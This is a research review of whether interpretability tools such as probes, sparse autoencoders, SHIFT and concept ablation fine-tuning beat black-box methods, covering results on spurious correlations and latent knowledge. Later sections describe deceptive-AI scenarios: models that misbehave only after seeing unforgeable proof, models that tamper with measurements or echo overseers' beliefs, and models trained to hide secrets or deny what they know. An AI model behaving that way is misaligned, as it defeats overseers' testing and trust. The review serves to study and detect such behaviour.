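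Many teams make up for a shortage of real examples by having a language model write labelled conversations. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many such conversations a probe needs to reach half of its eventual gain. The median was 22 for recognising high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for replies that follow the user's instruction. Within any single kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples of that kind were enough for all three concepts. The medians differed because what a probe learned from one kind of conversation transferred better to other kinds for some concepts than for others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the remaining kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following, where an unjustified refusal has little in common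 with a summary that contradicts its source. Twenty labels may therefore be plenty when a concept's examples are similar, but nearly useless when the concept covers several unrelated failures.

Someone has to define the concept in a prompt to generate the examples, and a language model could use the same definition to classify conversations directly. Language models also supplied or helped to check the labels in Checkervarty's test data, so a probe could not have scored higher there by detecting something those models had missed. Once a good written definition exists, the usual reason to train a probe is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the expense of running a second model on every request.

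A probe can also support fine-tuning rather than replace it. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes to extend a small set of preference labels to more data for fine-tuning. The relevant baseline here is fine-tuning on the original labels alone, or on labels that a prompted model added.

### Whether sparse autoencoders make better use of few labels

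A plain probe can combine thousands of numbers in any way that fits the training examples. If an SAE's features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them is less likely to overfit a small sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another.

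To build an SAE probe, they ranked the features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To test whether adding SAE probes to these five improved results, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores of the two picks. Under label noise and covariate shift (a change in the kind of input), the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so in those settings they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on the raw activations.

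| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as translations | SAE probe often worse |

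Most of these results come from Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. In one failure under covariate shift, a single feature used to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues had been more hopeful in an earlier write-up covering about 60 datasets. There, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27 per cent of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 examples. But the write-up also reported that at small sizes the SAE probes lost by their widest margins as well as winning by them. A win rate of 35 per cent helps only someone who can tell in advance which tasks fall within it, and thirty examples leave very little data for finding out. The earlier version had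 chosen both the SAE and the strongest baseline by their test scores, which nobody can do in practice. The later test made the choice on validation data, and the advantage disappeared. (The collection of datasets grew between the two versions, so the change of procedure may not explain all of the difference.)

The paper also shows how a weak baseline can make SAE probes appear to have an advantage. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When the researchers let them take each feature's maximum over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also read the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens.

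These baselines are all probes, so the null result is from a comparison between internals methods. It gives no reason to prefer a plain probe to a prompt.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test with far more labels. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user intends harm, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) that the probes had not seen in training. Others looked harmful but only asked for something harmless, such as repeating a passage in capitals.

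A plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes built on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes built on about 20 features fit it and also handled new examples from the same datasets, but they did noticeably worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Even a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in AUROC on the shifted prompts, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information. After this and several negative results from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

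The plain probe scored above 0.999, which left the SAE probes almost no room to do better. A harder task might have been more informative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked at whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Plain probes did better within a dataset, but results on new datasets were mixed, with both kinds of probe varying a good deal. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that earlier evaluations mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and may therefore have underrated SAEs. That criticism doesn't fit these two studies very well, since Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted up to half the labels and both teams tested on shifted data.

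Marks objected instead that forcing a probe to use only a few features tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of concepts. He thought even a perfect SAE might fail such a test. Nobody in the experiment looked at the features and decided which ones the classifier should rely on, so nobody used an understanding of the model. He would consider a test fair if people allowed or excluded features according to what they mean. He doesn't count a bare probe as interpretability, so its success suggested to him that interpretability as a whole is needed less often. He thought it was little evidence about SAEs in particular.

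Neel Nanda, a senior author of both the 113-task study and DeepMind's, replied that his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent result deserved, but he still counted it as evidence against SAEs. He argued that if SAEs are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A slightly lower score would not have bothered him, but he took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAEs were poor. His overall change of mind was also based on other failures and known defects in SAEs.

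The two positions are compatible. The experiment is evidence against SAEs as general-purpose input for classifiers, which is Nanda's point, but it doesn't show whether human judgement about features would help. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small trial closer to what Marks wanted, although they used a language model, OpenAI's o1, instead of a human. It read descriptions of eight features per task and ranked them by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, which was small compared with the drop the shift had caused. Excluding irrelevant features can't help much when the relevant one, like the feature for "living room", stops working on the new data.

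### When nobody can supply or name the concept

Sometimes the question is clear but nobody can label the answers. One family of methods tries to do without labels by using pairs of contradictory answers. For each question, such as whether a claim is true, the researcher appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activation at the last token of each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", removes the effect of the word itself. The remainder should mostly reflect which answer is correct, and the researcher looks for a direction that captures this.

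A probe trained without labels can find the wrong distinction if the data contains more than one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods on tasks with two possible predictions, one specified by the prompt and the other spurious. Most of the methods found whichever was more salient. Labels therefore specify which distinction the investigator means, in addition to supplying statistical power.

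In other cases, nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. A publisher may know how many readers each of thousands of headlines attracted but not what the successful ones have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are suited to such cases. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input when someone names it first, as in detecting whether a text is about basketball or making a model flatter users less, and an output when the task is to find it, as in explaining why some headlines do well.

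Their evidence is that this distinction separates the published successes of SAEs from the failures. Among the failures they count Kantamneni and colleagues' study and AxBench, an evaluation with 500 concepts that did include black-box baselines. In AxBench, both prompting a language model and logistic regression on activations detected concepts better than SAEs, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs did worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it was built from, and someone who knows the concept can work from the activation directly.

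Their main success comes from predicting an outcome, such as a headline's engagement or the party of a speaker in Congress. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text), selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe what the texts activating each feature have in common. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protest attract more readers. This task still requires a measured outcome for each text, and only the name of the concept is missing.

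The obvious black-box alternative is to show a language model a set of headlines and ask it what the popular ones have in common. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than this approach, and human raters found them more helpful. It also beat topic models and counts of short word sequences. This comparison is more relevant to whether SAEs have an advantage over black-box methods than anything in the 113-task study. The results call for some caution, because Peng and colleagues also developed the method, and a current language model may do better than the one they used.

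Another reason discovery might suit an imperfect tool is that a person can check a proposed hypothesis against the data. A misleading feature then wastes only the time spent checking it, whereas in a deployed detector it causes missed cases and false alarms. A participant in the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* made a similar distinction, saying that the negative probing results matter little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for unsupervised discovery.

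Even in discovery, though, simpler methods have matched SAEs in some cases. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences seemed to contain many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25 per cent of its labels. Another feature showed that machine-written texts in a dataset of human and machine writing ended in a full stop more often, which could give them away. Ordinary logistic regression also exposed both faults. For the second, the researchers ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

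In both cases they saw the fault through the SAE first, and a baseline is easier to interpret once the fault is known. Smith and colleagues also used an SAE feature, one for question marks, to notice that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They weren't sure they would have found this with linear probes alone, short of reading the data by hand. In a fair comparison, three teams would search a dataset for a planted fault without being told what to look for. One would use the SAE, another a plain probe, and the third a language model to read the examples.

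## Data that cannot tell the right rule from the wrong one

Even many labels may not determine which rule a classifier should learn. In Marks's pneumonia example, the sick and healthy X-rays come from different hospitals, so "has pneumonia" and "came from hospital A" predict the same label for every image.

Bayes' rule shows why more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not help. Let $r_1$ be the rule that goes by the patient's lungs and $r_2$ the rule that goes by the hospital. After $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the odds between the two rules are

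$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(r_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, r_1)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, r_2)}$$

Both rules give each observed label the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds between them. A million such images would rule out many other hypotheses but still not distinguish these two rules. Which rule a network ends up with depends on which is easier to learn, and a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of each image may be easier to learn than a faint shadow on a lung.

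A few exceptions are enough to tell the two rules apart. Suppose that ten of 1,000 images break the pattern because the patients were scanned at the "wrong" hospital, and that 10 per cent of all labels are mistaken. Each exception multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in favour of whichever rule it fits. If nine exceptions fit the lung rule and one fits the other, the odds shift towards the lung rule by a factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million.

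Ordinary training may still ignore the ten images, because the hospital rule already classifies about 99 per cent of images correctly. But researchers have standard remedies that don't require looking inside a model. If each exception gets a weight of 99, the ten together count as much as the other 990. If nobody recorded the hospital, a researcher can train one classifier, collect the cases it gets wrong, and train a second with extra weight on those. Ten cases are also enough to choose between two trained classifiers that disagree about them.

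A sample without exceptions doesn't prove that none exist. If 0.3 per cent of patients broke the pattern, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time, while a sample of 10,000 would contain about 30. So internals methods have an advantage here only if something prevents people from finding exceptions no matter how many cases they collect.

### Classifiers that agree on every available case

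In 2024 Marks defined a simplified version of this problem, which he called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. An investigator must determine which of two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, is more accurate across a task's full range of inputs, $D$. The investigator can draw inputs only from an ambiguous part of that range, $D_a$, where $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every $x$. The investigator may read both classifiers' activations on $D_a$ but may not see any labelled case on which they disagree.

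In the hard form of the problem, the investigator sees only $D_a$ from the task. In the relaxed form, the investigator also sees inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct answers. Black-box methods can use these inputs. One method trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled inputs. A few labels are then enough to pick the right classifier, but if nobody can supply them, the investigator needs another way to choose.

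In the hard form, the classifiers by definition give identical outputs on the available inputs, so testing them on those inputs cannot tell them apart. Their activations may differ, but the investigator can't use that difference to pick out the good classifier without also knowing what the right computation would look like.

Marks is mainly interested in two harder cases that involve whole models rather than classifiers. In one, a model waits to misbehave until it sees unforgeable proof that it could do real harm. The usual example of such proof is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't supply that proof, so the model would give the same answers as a trustworthy one in every test. But it might be considering whether it is being tested, and it might behave differently if it reached a different conclusion.

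The other case is a model that reports its overseers' beliefs instead of its own. On questions that people can answer reliably, its reports match those of an honest model. In this relaxed form of the problem, people can write harder questions that would separate the two, but nobody can mark the answers.

Marks expects reading features to fail in the second case. People name features from the texts that activate them, and a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to clever people" would be active on almost the same texts, at least among those a person can check. Telling these features apart would be as hard for the investigator as answering the original question about outputs.

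He is more hopeful about measurement tampering, where a model makes the measurements look right instead of achieving the result they are meant to record. Suppose a model is meant to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault monitored by cameras. A bad predictor would instead predict whether the cameras will show a diamond, so it would have to rely on information about cameras for every input, and even a crude tool might detect that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark for the relaxed form of this problem.

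A model may also contain nothing that separates the good case from the bad one. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center use the Fermat primality test as an example. The test takes a number $n$, picks another number $a$, and checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, also passes for every choice of $a$. A model that had learned only this test would treat 561 like a prime, and a readout could not find knowledge of the difference because the model would have none. The example shows that a model can rely on a pattern without representing what causes it. It doesn't prove that indistinguishable mechanisms exist, because better tests do separate 561 from the primes.

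### SHIFT on professors and nurses

The best-known attempt at the hard form is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

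They began by training a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT then has four steps.

1. **Find the features the classifier uses.** The researchers had trained SAEs on several components of every layer. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if the feature were set to zero. If $m$ is the loss on a biography $x$ and $a$ is the feature's activation, the effect is $m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$. Computing this separately for every feature would be slow, so they approximated it from gradients. They then added up the effects across each biography and averaged over biographies. This left 67 features above their threshold.
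2. **Have a person judge each feature.** The judge looked at the passages of general web text and books on which the feature was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most without it. The judge decided that 55 of the 67 had nothing to do with profession. One of them, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. **Ablate the irrelevant features.** The researchers set those 55 features to zero whenever the model ran.
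4. **Retrain, if needed.** Removing features can also damage what the classifier needs, so they optionally trained it again on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still switched off.

Unlike SHIFT, three methods in the comparison had labels from the balanced set. The "oracle" trained on those labels directly. The two "skylines" used them to choose what to ablate, 55 features in one and 55 neurons in the other. Concept bottleneck probing, the only other competing method without these labels, classifies a text using only its similarity to a list of named concepts.

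| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst of the four groups | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
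| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender under the training pattern, in which professors are men and nurses are women, so 50 per cent is ideal. The last column is the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, who make up half the set. It equals $P - G + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $P$ and $G$ are the overall accuracies for profession and gender, because a wrong answer about these people's profession is a right answer about their gender. The original classifier got about three-quarters of them wrong, but by the same arithmetic it got 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses right.

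SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle on overall accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group. The features the person chose also worked as well as features chosen using the missing labels (the feature skyline). Without retraining, SHIFT equalled the skyline on overall accuracy and beat it by 13 points on the worst group. The same procedure failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

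The judge read general text, which presumably includes male nurses and female professors. A commenter on Marks's 2024 essay suggested that this made the test closer to the relaxed form of the problem. Marks replied that the training biographies alone would have been enough, because some features were active only on female pronouns, which anyone could see from biographies of female nurses. Such a feature could in principle respond to "she" only when the word refers to a nurse, but he thought nobody would take that hypothesis seriously.

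His reply also explains how SHIFT can work when the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the biographies favour neither rule. A human judge chooses between the rules by knowing that "she" is not part of what it means to be a nurse. SHIFT lets the judge apply that knowledge to the model's internals. A fair baseline should therefore let a person apply the same knowledge without access to those internals.

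### Deleting the gendered words

The obvious way to do that is to delete the gendered words. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, reports removing pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, compared with 93.1 and 89.0 for SHIFT with retraining.

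This comparison depends on the choice of layer. Word deletion reached only 86.5 per cent with activations from layer 4, which the SHIFT experiment used. Somebody with no balanced data would need another reason to prefer layer 1, since a probe at either layer could fit the biased training set. One plausible reason is that early layers have had less opportunity to mix gender into the vectors for other words. In any case, the baseline takes so little work that the SHIFT result no longer shows a clear advantage for reading internals.

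The critique also includes a test of what SHIFT was doing. Ten of the 55 ablated features belonged to the embedding, where each token's vector does not yet contain anything about its neighbours, so removing a feature there is much like removing a word. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy and 72.3 per cent on the worst group, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Word identity alone could therefore provide most of the benefit, and the task hardly needed a language model. A probe trained on another model's embeddings of biased biographies, with the gendered words removed, reached 92.7 per cent accuracy.

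Neither comparison tested asking a capable language model whether each biography describes a nurse or a professor, which is what most people would try first today. That question defines the task, so the biased labels would not be needed. When the training data contains a spurious cue, reading internals has an advantage only if the intended rule is hard to put in a prompt, or if the investigator has to repair a particular classifier instead of replacing it.

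Marks accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT when both have the same resources. He distinguished testing whether a method works as intended from testing whether it beats the alternatives, and SHIFT had passed only the first test. Ablation might have left enough trace of gender for the classifier to relearn it during retraining, but it didn't. He also warned against defending SHIFT by claiming that it would keep working on tasks where word deletion fails. If SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to word deletion, it might fail on the same tasks. He described the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

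In another discussion, Marks said he wasn't sure that interpretability was useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He was impressed that SHIFT can remove a known one without labelled data that isolate gender. Word deletion can do this too, so the baseline undercuts the part of the result he valued most. Marks elsewhere listed SHIFT's ability to alert people to cues they hadn't noticed as a minor advantage, and word deletion can't do that. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could identify spurious correlations about as well.

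Marks still thinks the argument for using internals holds in principle, because few other techniques can work without the missing data. The argument is more convincing for cues that can't be deleted from the text. A gendered pronoun can be deleted because it is a separate word. But a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) may favour answers that flatter the user, and flattery can run through a whole paragraph that also contains the correct answer. The critique proposes tests of this kind, such as separating flattery from correctness in a reward model or using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception.

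### What later versions of the test measure

Several teams have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark, mostly to compare SAEs with one another. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, which makes the test cheap to repeat. *SAEBench* (2025), a broader benchmark, adds Amazon product reviews to the biographies and scores each SAE by the share of the lost accuracy it recovers:

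$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score 0.86. Ablating only the ten embedding features would score 0.76, so a high score isn't evidence that an SAE's features capture anything subtler than a list of words.

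SAEBench selects features automatically by how much they contribute to a probe. That makes sense for ranking SAEs, but a gender probe needs gender labels, and SHIFT was designed for investigators who have no labels that separate gender from profession.

Other work tries to improve SHIFT itself. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that SAEs specialised for a narrow subject raised SHIFT's profession accuracy on the biographies by 1.7 per cent. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds the features in much less running time. On three language models, it did about as well as SHIFT or slightly better, and it used fewer features, which leaves less to inspect by hand. But the test was again professors and nurses, where the simplest alternative is to delete a few words.

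Product reviews might be a better test, because the words that reveal the kind of product are more varied than pronouns. Marks suggested using these reviews to compare SHIFT directly with word deletion.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

The same difficulty arises when a model learns to write text instead of choosing a label. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If every training example is insecure code, the examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be harmful", and there is no way to tell from the data which rule the developer wanted.

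Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for such cases. The researcher finds directions in the model's activations that seem to be involved in the unwanted lesson, using an SAE or a simpler decomposition, and a person reads the texts associated with each direction and selects the ones to block. If the selected directions are $v_1, \dots, v_k$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then during fine-tuning every activation $h$ at the chosen layers becomes

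$$h \rightarrow h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

This removes whatever part of $h$ lies along those directions. Training cannot reduce the loss by making the model rely on a concept that is always absent, so the weights have to change in some other way. After training, the researcher removes the block and the model runs normally. The last step of SHIFT also retrains the model with the unwanted features switched off, but leaves them off permanently.

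Casademunt and colleagues first applied the technique to multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a task that Marks, one of the researchers, describes as only slightly richer than classification. He reports that models trained on insecure code with the technique still learned to write such code but were, in the best case, ten times less misaligned than models trained in the standard way. The SHIFT critique calls this work one of several promising follow-ups on more complex data, but it describes them all as fairly artificial and asks for tests on distinctions that matter for safety.

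The tenfold figure compares the technique with ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code alone, which follows Marks's condition that nobody may change the training data. Outside an experiment, a developer could add ordinary conversations in which the assistant behaves well, which would be evidence against the rule "be harmful". Or the developer could rewrite the prompts so that the user openly asks for insecure code, which would make obedience a simpler explanation than malice. If either worked as well as the technique, the technique would have no advantage in this case. It would still have an advantage if the developer couldn't anticipate the unwanted lesson and so didn't know which conversations to add, because a person might still recognise the lesson in a list of active directions.

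### Whether the data are ever really missing

Marks attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning without data that isolates the part in question. One commenter replied that they didn't expect such data to be unavailable in practice if people put a lot of effort into creating it, and assumed that people would be putting a lot of effort into interpretability anyway.

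A fair comparison in any of the experiments described so far would give black-box methods the same budget as interpretability methods. SHIFT requires SAEs for the model, which take a large amount of computation to train, though only once, and then somebody has to inspect dozens of features. With far less work, a researcher could swap "he" and "she" in half the biographies so that gender no longer predicts profession in the training set. The X-ray data is harder to fix, and Marks points out that separating disease from hospital might mean moving sick patients. But a few exceptions to the correlation are enough to choose between two classifiers, and a third hospital that treats both kinds of patient could supply them. Training an SAE for X-ray images would also cost money, and somebody would have to recognise which of its features meant "hospital".

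The reply is much weaker against a model that waits for proof testers cannot give it. If the model is waiting for the factors of RSA-2048, testers cannot produce them with any feasible effort, however realistic they make the tests. Greater effort may even mislead them, because each additional pass would look like evidence of good behaviour while leaving the likelihood ratio at 1. Researchers might instead steer the activations so that the model acts as if it had seen the proof.

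It is also weak against a model that reports what its overseers believe, because people already have the inputs and lack only the ability to grade the answers. Experts could help by grading questions that ordinary overseers would get wrong, which would penalise a model that had learned to repeat those overseers' mistakes. But a model that had learned to predict the experts would pass, and the same ambiguity would remain on questions the experts get wrong. Marks and colleagues mention the same worry about models trained on human approval. If approval and good behaviour predict the reward equally well on everything people can judge, training does not favour good behaviour on the rest.

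The commenter is probably right about most tasks that people now use to test these methods, and Marks is probably right that some important data will stay out of reach. But the successes of internals methods come from the first group. Nobody has yet shown that reading features can separate "true" from "what an expert would say", and Marks himself expects the current way of labelling features to fail at it. Measurement tampering lies in between, because the missing labels are a real obstacle but "camera" is an easy concept to recognise. In 2024 Marks proposed it as a test for the whole field, and said he would worry about the usefulness of interpretability tools elsewhere if they couldn't set the best score on Redwood's benchmark.

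## Latent states that outputs never express

A model may represent the truth while reporting what its overseers believe, or represent a secret word that it refuses to name. Whether reading its activations works better than black-box methods in such cases depends on why its outputs omit this information.

A model's outputs often leave out a latent state only because nobody has asked about it well. A model translating an angry letter may represent the writer's anger, and would report it if asked. A good prompt recovers a state like this, so a tool that finds it in the activations has no advantage. Training can also teach a model to withhold or deny a state. An internals method can then have an advantage, but only if the training also defeats the usual ways of getting around a refusal, such as prefilling the response or switching languages. A model may also be unable to report a state because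 the computation that answers questions about the model has no access to it. Rewording the question would not help in that case, although the state might still affect behaviour in ways an investigator could notice.

When a model is willing to answer, asking it directly can work much better than using an activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave an oracle the activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three open models named details such as the person's favourite food correctly about 14 per cent of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. They were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the format of the question matters even with a willing model.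 The experiment did achieve its purpose, which was to show that an oracle can find facts that appear nowhere in the text.

### Testing whether the model uses what a readout finds

If a tool can decode a state from a model's activations, the activations contain information about that state. But the model may not use that information, and the tool may have supplied part of the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets and checked whether the tools were supplying the answers by running them on the original models, without that training. The readouts from the original models didn't help an investigator, apart from a small signal in one task, so the useful information came from the training to keep secrets.

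Transferring a probe to a new context is a harder test. A probe trained while a model answers truthfully might be detecting the truth or only the answer the model is about to give, since the two match. If it still tracks the truth in a context where the model answers falsely, it wasn't detecting the answer.

Only an intervention tests directly whether the model uses the state. The researcher changes the state, leaves the rest of the activation alone, and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted and by more than it does after an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that included a line of code rewarding even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations did. The researchers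 changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had less effect.

This is good evidence that the model was using a belief about the reward, but it isn't evidence that reading internals beats black-box methods, because a black-box experiment also reveals the reward's influence. When the researchers removed the line of code, the model gave an odd number every time.

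### Quirky language models

The transfer test has a fairly long history. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. For example, a model asked to check a sum in a Bob context should accept the true total with its first digit raised by one, so Bob's answers are not simply Alice's reversed.

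Mallen and Belrose trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can grade only easy questions and the model is truthful only on those.

The training data have the same defect as the X-rays from two hospitals. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model will give usually coincide, so the labels cannot determine which of them a probe learns to read. In practice it depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the correct answer into Bob's contexts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and Belrose therefore chose the earliest layer $l$ for which

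$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\bigl(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5\bigr)$$

where both scores come from the kind of data the probe was trained on. The rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts.

The table gives AUROC against the correct answers on hard questions, averaged over models. The probe is the simplest one, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false.

| Questions | Model's answers with Bob | Probe with Bob | Model's answers with Alice |
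|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Subtraction | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Science | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Regional capitals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Published average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The probe did much better than the model's own output on arithmetic, where Bob's rule makes the answers badly wrong, but worse than the model's output on capitals. With Alice's name in the prompt, the model's answers were better than the probe's on average. The models would have reported this knowledge if asked in the right way, so the probe has an advantage only for an investigator who doesn't know that the name matters and wouldn't discover it by trying different names.

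Mallen and Belrose also built a detector that needs no examples of false answers. They combined the outputs of the probes at every layer into one vector $x$ per question and fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the vectors for Alice's easy questions. They then scored each new question by its distance from that distribution, $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.94. A search for the word "Bob" would have scored 1.0, so the result is interesting only as a model for cases where nothing in the text marks the change.

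These experiments test decoding and transfer. Mallen and Belrose left to future work the causal test, which would change Alice's representation to see whether Bob's answers change. They also note that their set-up doesn't cover the harder case that worries Marks, a model that never tracks the truth but agrees with it wherever people can check.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues studied three kinds of models that come closer to deliberate concealment. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The second kind follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The Taboo and gender models had to infer their secrets during training, because the training data never states them.

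The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For instance, when they asked a Taboo model for hints about a word of its choice, it kept choosing its secret word. They then showed a smaller language model one exchange with the model keeping the secret, along with the output of one tool, and had it guess the secret. Some exchanges used an ordinary request as the prompt, and others used a prompt that demanded the secret.

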